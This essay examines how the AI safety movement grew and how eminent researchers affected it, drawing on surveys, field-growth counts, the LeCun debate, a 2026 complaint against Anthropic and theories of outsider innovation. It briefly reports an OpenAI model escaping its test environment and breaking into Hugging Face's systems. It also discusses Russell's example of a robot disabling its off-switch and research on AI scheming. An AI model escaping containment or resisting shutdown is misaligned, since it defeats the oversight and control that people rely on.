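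He told Wiblin that his mathematical work over the previous eight months had made him much more optimistic about preventing AI from causing harm of its own accord. Fortune (2026) had reported on his optimism in January, and noted that most leading companies were taking the opposite approach by building AI agents. His guarantees hold only if the training meets certain conditions, and they do not stop people from misusing a safe system. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than accidental loss of control. Critics doubt that the method would work as well in practice, or that it would be ready in time. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April, but building a model to match the leading companies' would cost billions.

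By October 2026 the Canadian and German governments had committed more than $200 million to LawZero. That month Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", urging those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to release. He rejected the argument that American companies must win the race because China otherwise would. He also rejected each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to "those who warned us much earlier".

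Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the best argument for staying at an AI company. And if the most careful people leave, their replacements may care less. His case for leaving depends on whether safety staff can change what their companies do, and he is more certain about that than his evidence supports. He also has an interest in the answer, since he tells the same readers that LawZero and similar groups need more people.

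Five days later Hinton and Bengio joined more than 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and record failures, BetaKit reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). That summer an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories wanted developers to report every such incident to the body, which would eventually make it public.

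## What changed after eminent researchers joined, and what did not?

After Bengio and Hinton joined in 2023, AI safety gained prestige and the attention of governments. Its staff and paper output also grew, but both had been growing for years. The typical AI researcher's estimate of the risk of human extinction did not change. High status therefore seems to have mattered more to the movement's success than to its emergence, though it helped with some kinds of success more than others. It is hard to say how much status helped, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the same months.

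### Two statements and an international report

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed early, and tens of thousands of people followed. Hinton did not sign. No leading company paused, and Frazier concluded a year later that the letter had drawn headlines but had not slowed AI development.

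In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a paper on opinion at Harvard, quotes its claim that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement also compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with hundreds of other researchers and business leaders, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of those three executives had signed the March letter. The difference is probably that they could endorse the new statement and carry on training their next models.

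Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been warning of extinction from AI for about twenty years before eminent researchers signed a statement giving the same warning. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Neither poll shows that the famous signatories persuaded anyone, because nobody had asked people about the same wording before the statement came out.

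Bengio's appointment to chair the International AI Safety Report is better evidence that status mattered. Governments commissioned the report at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and about 30 countries nominated advisers to it. Around 100 experts worked on the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks, but it doesn't recommend policies. The governments needed a chair whose authority other scientists would accept, so they were very unlikely to have chosen a self-taught writer.

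*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* cites the 2025 edition as an example of reports that concentrate on control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness. That is too harsh, since the edition has a section on bias. But the complaint shows why the choice of chair mattered. Governments were now getting much of their summary of the science from someone who shared AI safety's main worry.

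### How fast the field grew

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in technical AI safety | about 300 (2022) | about 600 (2025) |
| Staff in policy, governance and advocacy | about 100 (2022) | about 500 (2025) |
| Safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences | 938 (2022) | 1,871 (2024) |
| AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | 5% (2022) | 5% (2023) |

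The staff figures are rough estimates of full-time equivalents from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong. The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn entries and publications, then made an intuitive guess. The 2025 list also includes organisations that the 2022 list had missed, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting. One commenter noticed that the author kept revising past figures upwards, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the latest one.

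The post's graphs show technical work growing slowly until about 2020 and quickly after that. However, the author assumed that every organisation had always had its current number of staff. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as having 30 safety staff in every year since 2010. The curve therefore rises only when someone founds an organisation, not when an existing one hires people. The graphs still show that people were founding technical safety groups at a growing rate about three years before Bengio and Hinton made their public statements.

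The author's 2022 forecast allows a better check. Based on the trend before ChatGPT, it put the number of people working on technical safety in 2025 at 484. The 2025 count was 604. If the field had about 300 people in 2022, the old trend accounts for 184 of the 304 who joined, or about 60%. ChatGPT, the converts, new money and the longer list of organisations together account for the other 120 or so.

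Policy work probably changed more. The author found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest in 2022, and over 300 in 2025. This count doesn't depend on which organisations the author knew about, although some of the growth may come from the label becoming more fashionable. If eminent researchers helped recruitment anywhere, policy is a likely place, because that part of the field most needs governments to listen.

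Safety research grew, but it may still have fallen further behind research on making AI more capable, which is the gap the movement complained about. Another commenter on the post estimated that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. At those rates, the gap would keep widening.

The paper counts in *Mind the Gap!* also show growth both before and after 2023. The number rose 84% from 2020 to 2022, from 510 to 938, and then 99% over the next two years. The converts may account for a small part of that acceleration. But the totals combine safety with ethics, leave out preprints and forum posts, and would have risen anyway if the conferences accepted more papers on every subject.

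### Separating the converts from ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all followed by the end of May. A student who took up AI safety that summer could have been reacting to any of these. The causes are also linked, because the language models did much to persuade Bengio and Hinton of the risks, so anyone the two men then persuaded would have been influenced indirectly by the models.

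The movement's growth before 2023 shows that it could expand without eminent researchers. One reason is that it had money. Ahmed and colleagues report that the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, put large sums into the community in 2022. But the fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt that November, so growth might have slowed if nothing else had happened.

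One way to separate the two causes would be to compare AI safety with AI ethics. Language models affected both fields, while Bengio and Hinton lent their names mainly to the first. Suppose (with invented numbers) that safety papers tripled between 2022 and 2024 and ethics papers doubled:

relative growth = (3 ÷ 1) / (2 ÷ 1) = 1.5

Safety would then have grown 50% more than expected from the growth of ethics. The weakness of this comparison is that ChatGPT probably would have helped safety more than ethics even without the converts, because it was close to the systems safety researchers had been worrying about.

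Dated records of applications to safety programmes would help separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the converts. Sixteen weeks passed between the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter. If applications jumped in those weeks, ChatGPT is the likelier cause, and if they jumped only after May, the converts look more important. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, but that figure doesn't show when the increase happened. Researchers could also compare students in Montreal and Toronto, where Bengio and Hinton had taught, with students in similar departments elsewhere who could use ChatGPT but had no convert in their department.

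### What other AI researchers think

Two surveys, one from before these events and one from after, suggest that neither ChatGPT nor the converts made the typical AI researcher think extinction more likely. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, led both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered, with the one from 2022, before ChatGPT.

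Over fourteen months, respondents moved their forecasts of when machines would match human performance 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the wording of the question. But the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was still 5%, as in 2016. The mean fell from 14% to 9%. When Grace's team asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median again stayed at 5% and the mean hardly changed.

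The questions were about whether a disaster would ever happen, so a researcher could have given the same estimate as before while worrying more that it would happen soon. If many researchers had become more worried in this way, one would expect more support for safety research. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give safety research a higher priority, only slightly more than in 2022. Respondents were also divided about the pause letter's main idea. About 35% would have felt most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, and 38% if it progressed faster.

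Most of them thought Russell had identified a real problem, and a majority called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. So, like Bengio in 2019, most of them respected Russell's argument without changing their plans.

AI researchers look even less worried about existential risk in the newest large survey. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%).

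This is consistent with the earlier surveys. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening. The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since they put "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1%) in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives about 12%, or less if some answers were counted in more than one category. That would be slightly more than the largest single category, but still a small minority.

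Belief that human-level AI is coming made a difference, as it had for Bengio and Hinton. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. But those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the earlier surveys, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is a good answer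 to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented among the respondents.

AI Impacts adds that 15% of the people it contacted took part, compared with 4% in the other survey. O'Donovan's team reports a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The team received 4,260 usable answers from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%. Neither sample necessarily represents the field. The newer answers date from June and July 2024, so they can't show what researchers think after two more years of rapid progress.

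### LeCun's dissent

The best-known researchers also disagreed with each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thought it was effectively zero. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, so ignorance of deep learning can't explain his view.

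LeCun denied that intelligent machines would want to dominate anyone. He also argued that language models would not lead to human-level AI because they lacked a proper understanding of the physical world and could not plan. He thought it was too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe, since nobody had a design for it. He compared this to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had built one.

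Bengio had used almost the same comparison, with aeroplanes, but gave it up after GPT-4 because he thought researchers might soon find whatever was still missing. Even if LeCun is right that language models lack something important, it doesn't follow that the danger is remote. His objection has also become weaker as the models have improved.

LeCun also argued that engineers would build in safeguards and correct their mistakes as they went, as they did with cars and aircraft. He and Russell debated this publicly on Facebook in 2019. Russell argued, much as Omohundro had, that a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would press a button to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, which would be easy to add.

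LeCun's reply is reasonable for a coffee robot, because its designer can foresee the button. It is less convincing for a machine that can get around safeguards in ways its designers have not thought of, and trial and error stops working if the machine can prevent people from correcting it. The extent of the two men's disagreement depends on whether people will meet weaker versions of each failure first and learn from them.

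LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building large language models, so he had an interest in the answer, as Bengio now does at LawZero. The disagreement among the three prizewinners also limits how much their standing can help the movement, because a politician who wanted to defer to the most eminent scientists would have to choose which of them to believe.

Many other experts may not have weighed the arguments at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, about two years after newspapers around the world reported Hinton's warnings.

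### What remained from the outsider years

The community that the outsiders built has kept many of its habits. Ahmed and colleagues studied four of them and argue that they reinforce one another: online discussion and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university group, follow debates on a forum, take its career advice, and join an AI company, while still reading and discussing papers on the same forum.

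The best objection to this account is that it would also describe many healthy fields. Biologists and economists have student societies, prizes and websites too. Ahmed and colleagues studied only the AI safety community in depth, so they cannot show that it is unusually closed. Frazier thought the community was hard to dismiss as insular, because its members came from many countries and professions and included people who built AI and would lose most from strict regulation. But people in different professions can share assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues treated the members' spread across industry, universities and policy organisations as a source of the community's influence.

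*Mind the Gap!* measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. It used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, then mapped who had written with whom between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one of the two groups, and that 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between them.

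The divide is real but less stark than it looks from these figures. People usually write papers with others who work on the same subject, and the study did not measure how separate other neighbouring fields are. Of the researchers with at least two of the papers, 51% had a mixed record rather than a purely safety or purely ethics one. The best-connected 1% of researchers lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but shuffling the labels at random only lowered this to 53%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the split between safety and ethics.

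A more persistent divide separates AI safety from ordinary academic science. David Krueger, the former student who helped interest Bengio in the subject, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research an extremely hot topic in computer science departments.

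Acceptance has not brought the community fully into academic life. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong or as preprints, and much of the money comes from a few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so the magazine's criticism is harder to dismiss as hostile. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers who don't attend the mainstream conferences or read their papers keep rediscovering existing methods.

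Safety researchers have two good replies to the charge of insularity. The first is that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. The second is that peer review in computer science often works badly. Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and some reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds now rely on preprints for the same reasons.

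These are good reasons to avoid slow journals, but not to avoid critics. Some researchers have compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with 1970s studies that tried to teach apes language. The ape researchers were close to their animals and hoped for success, and they read too much into what they saw. People who expect AI systems to deceive them could make the same mistake. Sceptical colleagues could help by designing tests with proper controls, which need not take as long as publishing in a journal.

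### Why origins do not settle the question

The AI safety community's beginnings on mailing lists and Hinton's Nobel Prize don't show whether the community's claims are true. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot is equally good or bad on a blog or in *Science*. Rejecting it because of who first made it would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

Origins can still affect how much weight to give to people's agreement. The relevant quantity is

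strength of the evidence = P(they believe it | it is true) / P(they believe it | it is false)

Suppose (with invented numbers) that members of a close-knit forum would have a 90% chance of coming to believe in the danger whether or not it was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so their agreement is no evidence either way. Suppose also that an eminent sceptic would have a 30% chance of coming to believe in the danger if it was real and a 10% chance if it was not. The sceptic's conversion would then have a ratio of 3, which is some evidence that the danger is real. A refusal like LeCun's would have a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.8, which is slight evidence against it.

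This was a sensible reason to take more notice when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, but a limited one, because their conversions were hardly independent of each other. A ratio of 1 would justify ignoring the forum's opinion, but not the arguments and experiments its members produced.

### A complaint against Anthropic

By November 2026, eminent people were complaining about Anthropic, a company that had grown out of AI safety. Its founders in 2021 were former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four others. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and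 of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. The center added that in February the company had dropped a commitment to pause on its own if necessary. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion. By 24 November, the statement had over 1,000 signatures.

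The signatories at the launch included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Most of the famous signatories had earned their reputations outside AI. The insiders included Judea Pearl, whom Russell's book had converted, and Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the sceptical panel of 2009. Krueger and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also signed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not on the launch list, though a month earlier Bengio had urged safety researchers to leave the leading companies.

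One part of the AI safety world has therefore now organised a complaint by high-status figures against another part. Anthropic's chief executive signed the extinction statement that the same non-profit published in 2023. For Soares and Krueger, the complaint is largely the movement's old one, with a new target because a company from within the movement is now among the leaders of the race. The headline of Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) has the same emphasis.

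Others who signed probably had a different complaint. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on companies sharing their models openly. They could object to Anthropic's influence over regulation without objecting to fast AI development. The signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", wording that is compatible with both views. An accelerationist can take it to mean too many rules, while the Center for AI Safety accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Some signatories also run AI companies and might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered.

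Anthropic has long argued in its main defence that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier. Its supporters can point to some restraint. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* mentions that the company voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which some forecasters took as a sign that AI now had dangerous capabilities. But every competitor can use the same defence, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

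Frickel and Gross would expect so many eminent complainants to make a new movement more likely, but so far the complainants share only an objection. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in a statement that Constantin quotes that the people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". A movement needs a shared programme, and people who want AI built faster are unlikely to agree on one with people who want it to stop.

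## Do theories of outsider innovation explain the case better?

Theories of outsider innovation explain some features of AI safety that Frickel and Gross's proposition does not, such as why people outside AI research took up a problem that its leaders neglected. But most of these theories explain where new ideas come from or how an outsider's idea wins acceptance, rather than how movements begin, so they and the proposition could both be true.

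### Where new ideas come from

Outsiders may find it easier to have original ideas because they do not share a field's assumptions. *Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle* (Cattani, Ferriani and Lanza, 2017) traces this idea to 1667, when Thomas Sprat, the historian of the Royal Society, argued that a glance from an angle can reveal a new aspect of nature. The sociologist Robert Merton called the advantage "focused naïveté". Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh, in a 1983 study of marginality and innovation quoted in the paper, describe it as "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories". It lets outsiders attack problems that specialists consider impossible or uninteresting.

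Human-level AI was a subject of this kind in the early 2000s, if Yudkowsky was right that AI researchers had a taboo against discussing it. A self-taught writer with no post in the field could ignore the taboo at little risk.

Gieryn and Hirsh's description explains only why outsiders try, so it gives no reason to romanticize them. Someone who doesn't know why specialists think a problem is impossible will attempt it whether or not the specialists are right. Stories about successful outsiders also leave out the many who failed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 outsiders and 100 insiders propose new ideas, and that 1% of the outsiders and 5% of the insiders are right. Ten outsiders and five insiders then succeed, so two-thirds of the successes come from outsiders even though each insider was five times as likely to be right.

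Some evidence suggests that people from other fields are good at solving problems. In *Lessons Learned From Outside Innovators*, Ferriani and Cattani (2025) cite research on online contests covering 166 problems from 26 companies, in which most of the breakthrough solutions came from people who worked far from the problem's field. However, the companies had already decided what the problems were and could check the answers. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, by contrast, were trying to convince a field that it had a problem.

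McLaughlin (2001), in *Optimal Marginality*, rejects both the romantic view that innovation comes from outsiders and the opposite view that it comes from people at the centre of institutions and networks. He thinks some kinds of marginality lead to insight and others only to marginal ideas. His example is Erich Fromm, a German psychoanalyst who revised Freud's theory from a position near, but not at, the centre of psychoanalysis. Such a person knows a tradition well enough to change it, but has less reason than a loyal follower to defend it. One case can only illustrate this idea, and McLaughlin calls for comparative research to test it.

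Ferriani and Cattani found a similar pattern in a much larger group when they mapped who had worked with whom among about 12,000 Hollywood film artists. Creative success was most common among artists positioned between the network's core and its edge, and film crews that mixed central and peripheral people did better than less mixed ones. Part of this could be reverse causation, since a little-known director who makes a good film will attract better-connected collaborators.

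If optimal marginality explains AI safety, the field's main arguments should have come from people who knew AI well but did not lead AI research. Omohundro, a former professor of computer science who built his argument on ideas that AI researchers already used, fits this description best. Good, a statistician who had presented his ideas to AI researchers, also fits fairly well.

Yudkowsky was further from the centre of the field than the theory predicts. He had no training or post in AI, yet by 2003, several years before Omohundro's paper, he had written about the goals a superintelligent machine should have. Russell was closer to the centre than the theory predicts, but he worked out how a machine's uncertainty about its objective could lead it to let people switch it off. Yudkowsky would fit the theory if he were counted as near the centre of a smaller circle that took general AI seriously,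 but almost everyone is near the centre of some circle, so the theory would then exclude hardly anybody.

### How an outsider's idea wins acceptance

Outsiders' distance from a field helps them think differently, but it also deprives them of the credentials and contacts they need to be believed. Cattani and colleagues call this the outsider puzzle. They study it through the case of John Harrison, an eighteenth-century carpenter and self-taught clockmaker who found a way to measure longitude at sea.

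The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a sailor who knows both the local time and the time at the home port can work out how far east or west the ship has gone:

difference in longitude = 15° × difference in time (in hours)

Finding longitude with a clock requires one that keeps good time for weeks on a rolling ship, and nobody had built one. Most astronomers preferred to work out the time from the position of the moon. In 1707 four British warships were wrecked off the Isles of Scilly, and nearly 2,000 men died. Seven years later Parliament offered £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree, which allows a clock an error of two minutes. Parliament also set up a board of politicians, naval officers and astronomers to judge the proposals. Isaac Newton, a member of the board, insisted that the answer would come from astronomers, not watchmakers.

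On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, Harrison's fourth timekeeper had an average error of 39.2 seconds, or about 0.16 degrees, which was three times as accurate as the prize required. The board accepted the result but would not pay the full amount until Harrison explained how the watch worked and showed that others like it could be made. He received half the prize in 1765. King George III later tested another of his watches and took his side, and Harrison got most of the rest in 1773, 47 years after he first heard of the prize.

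Cattani and colleagues attribute Harrison's eventual success to a combination of three causes. The shipwreck made people willing to consider unusual proposals. Several audiences with different interests judged his work. Sailors liked a method that was quick and easy to use, while many of the astronomers wanted their own method to win. Harrison also kept improving his clocks and arguing his case for decades.

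He also had more help from insiders than the lone-genius story suggests. Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, sent him to the instrument maker George Graham, who lent him money. Graham, Halley and three other members of the Royal Society recommended his first sea clock to the Admiralty, and in 1749 the society gave him its highest medal. His worst troubles came after these supporters had died and astronomers had improved their own method. Nevil Maskelyne, an advocate of that method, then joined the board judging Harrison. Still, the board had one good reason to delay. Viscount Barrington, a member, pointed out that nobody knew whether other clocks could match Harrison's, and a single excellent watch would not have helped the rest of the navy.

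Harrison wrote so badly that he needed what Ferriani and Cattani call translators, such as Graham and the optician James Short, to explain his work to scholars. Russell did something similar for AI safety when he restated older worries in the language of machine learning, and so did *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by younger researchers. In an experiment by Ferriani and Cattani, professionals rated an innovator's pitch 20% higher when it included their own jargon. This supports the idea that wording matters, though it is easier to get a good rating for a pitch than to change a field's priorities.

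The other similarity is that audiences reacted differently. Ferriani and Cattani report that in film, critics tend to support artists at the margins of the field, while peers often favour fellow insiders. Private donors similarly supported AI safety long before most AI researchers would. Governments later commissioned an international report on the dangers, while the typical researcher's estimate of the risk stayed the same. Theories that treat acceptance as a single event would leave out these differences between audiences.

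The comparison fails on timing. The shipwreck happened before Harrison began his work on longitude, and it led to the prize that attracted him. ChatGPT, the nearest equivalent for AI safety, came out about two decades after Yudkowsky and Bostrom started writing about the danger. That shock can help explain why people listened in 2023, but not why the movement began.

Harrison could prove his point by testing his watch on a voyage to Barbados, and even people who disliked him had to accept the result. The early advocates of AI safety could not do the same, because nobody in 2008 could test whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off. When an argument is hard to test, people probably rely more on the reputation of whoever makes it, which could be one reason eminent converts mattered so much to AI safety's later success. But Cattani and colleagues say they use Harrison's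 case to illustrate their theory, not to test it, and Harrison was seeking a reward for an invention rather than starting a movement.

### Eminent researchers as an obstacle

Leading researchers can also slow the acceptance of new ideas just by being in the field. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, an idea often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time". Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019).

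They started with 12,935 elite scientists and found 452 who had died while still active in research. They used software that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a star's death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average.

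The rise is relative because activity in both groups of subfields tended to decline with age. The calculation is roughly

relative change = (after ÷ before, where the star died) ÷ (after ÷ before, where the star lived) − 1

Suppose (with invented numbers) that outsiders' papers fell from 100 to 80 a year in subfields where the star lived, and from 100 to 87 where the star died. The star's death would then be associated with a relative increase of about 9% (0.87 ÷ 0.80 − 1), even though the number of papers fell in both groups.

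The extra papers came mainly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere. Their work was unusually influential. The number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

Few of the stars could have used official power to keep these people out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the main funding panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think newcomers were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They cite an increase of about 13% where the dead star's citations were above the median and about 4% where they were below it. This correlation does not prove that reluctance was the cause.

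Applied to AI, the theory predicts that newcomers would stay away while the field's leaders were satisfied with its direction. But the founders of AI safety set up institutes and criticised the field while its leaders were alive and working. They could do this because they did not compete with those leaders for grants, posts or journal space. The theory describes academics better. Most of them dismissed alignment until quite recently, so a young researcher could have hurt their career by working on it.

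Bengio and Hinton's change of mind might have had an effect like a star scientist's death, because a student who worked on AI safety no longer had to worry about contradicting them. But people were already founding technical safety groups at a growing rate by about 2020, so the conversions could only have added to that growth. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

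Their "outsiders" also differed from Yudkowsky. The newcomers they could trace were on the faculty of American medical schools or had funding from the National Institutes of Health. These newcomers were outsiders in the way a heart specialist is an outsider to kidney research. The study therefore shows that trained scientists can bring useful ideas from one specialty to another, but it provides no evidence about people without any scientific training.

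In a shorter article on the study, Azoulay and Graff Zivin compare scientific fields to guilds whose elite members control entry. They also found that the newcomers often became stars themselves. They suggest that elite control may help a young field, because its members can build on shared assumptions instead of defending them. AI safety's founders may have benefited from working in a close-knit group at first, but the same closeness could now discourage newcomers with different views. The study has weak evidence for such an effect. After a star died, subfields whose researchers often worked together in small groups attracted fewer outsiders than other subfields, though the difference was not statistically significant.

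### How an idea becomes a movement

An idea can be available for decades before anyone builds a field on it, as Good's idea of an intelligence explosion was. In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) sought to explain how experimental psychology became a separate science in Germany in the late nineteenth century. They argued that a new science grows when people can make a career of it, which often happens when someone trained in one role moves into another and brings the old methods along.

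Wilhelm Wundt is their best-known example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*, he earned a doctorate in medicine and spent seven years as assistant to Hermann von Helmholtz, a leading physiologist. When Helmholtz left Heidelberg in 1871, the university passed Wundt over as his replacement. Wundt then took a chair of philosophy in Zürich and a better one in Leipzig in 1875. Philosophers had long discussed the mind, and physiologists brought experimental methods to the subject. Hatfield (2020) describes how they measured reaction times, for example, to find out how long mental processes take.

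Ben-David and Collins's theory can explain why Wiener and Good founded no movement. In 1965 nobody could earn a living by studying how to control intelligent machines, so a student who found Good's paper convincing would have had to work on something else. The theory also fits the events of 2014–16, when young machine-learning researchers brought their methods to questions that philosophers and bloggers had raised, and universities and companies began to pay them for it.

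The theory is less helpful for the years before that. Bostrom brought a philosopher's methods to a question about AI, but he stayed in philosophy. Yudkowsky had no earlier profession to bring methods from. Both men worked on AI safety full time because donors and a university paid for new institutes, whereas Wundt took over chairs that already existed. Their careers support the general point that a new field needs paid positions, but not the more specific claim that it grows when people move between established roles. Historians have also criticized the original account of psychology, including Dorothy Ross a year after it appeared.

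Wundt's career is consistent with Frickel and Gross's claim. He held an important chair at Leipzig when he built up experimental psychology there, so he was a high-status intellectual actor even though he had come from another discipline. The same was true of Bekhterev in Russia.

Arthur disagrees with Frickel and Gross more directly. She argues that many new disciplines come from organised action by political and intellectual outsiders, which she calls "new knowledge movements". Her two cases are women's studies and Asian American studies in the United States, both linked to political movements outside the university. On this theory, people in a social movement come to believe that universities are ignoring something important and use the movement's members and methods to change what universities teach and study.

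AI safety did grow partly out of transhumanist circles outside the field, around the Extropians mailing list and the first Singularity Summit. Arthur's theory can also explain how a group with little academic standing could organise, since it could get members, meeting places and a sense of purpose from a wider movement. The other theories explain this less well.

However, transhumanism was tiny compared with feminism and could not pressure universities through protests or large numbers of students. AI safety relied on a few wealthy donors instead. Its founders also had a different aim: to change how people built a technology. A new university department would not have achieved this if companies carried on as before. Both of Arthur's cases are disciplines that came into existence, so they can show that outsiders sometimes succeed but not how often.

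### Which theories conflict with Frickel and Gross?

| Theory | What it mainly explains | Best fit in AI safety | Worst fit in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused naïveté | Origin of ideas | Yudkowsky took up a subject that researchers avoided | Russell, an expert, also had original ideas |
| Optimal marginality | Origin of ideas | Omohundro and Good | Yudkowsky and Russell |
| The outsider puzzle | Acceptance | Insiders restated the argument for their colleagues | The shock came after the movement began |
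| Deterrence by stars | Acceptance | Academics stayed away from the subject | The founders were not deterred |
| Carrying methods between roles | Birth of a discipline | Machine-learning researchers took paid safety jobs | The founders' posts were new |
| New knowledge movements | Birth of a movement | Transhumanist mailing lists and events | Donors mattered more than numbers |

The theories about the origin of ideas do not conflict with Frickel and Gross's proposition, because an unknown person could have an idea and an eminent one could start a movement around it. The outsider puzzle is also compatible with what they say about resources and framing, as Harrison's translators did the framing for him.

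The proposition may be compatible with Azoulay and colleagues' study of star scientists who died, even though that study treats eminent scientists as an obstacle to change. Frickel and Gross expect eminent people to encourage movements only when they have complaints, and most stars are presumably content with a field they lead. Satisfied stars could therefore deter newcomers even if dissatisfied ones attracted them. Azoulay and colleagues did not record what the stars thought of their fields, so their data cannot test this.

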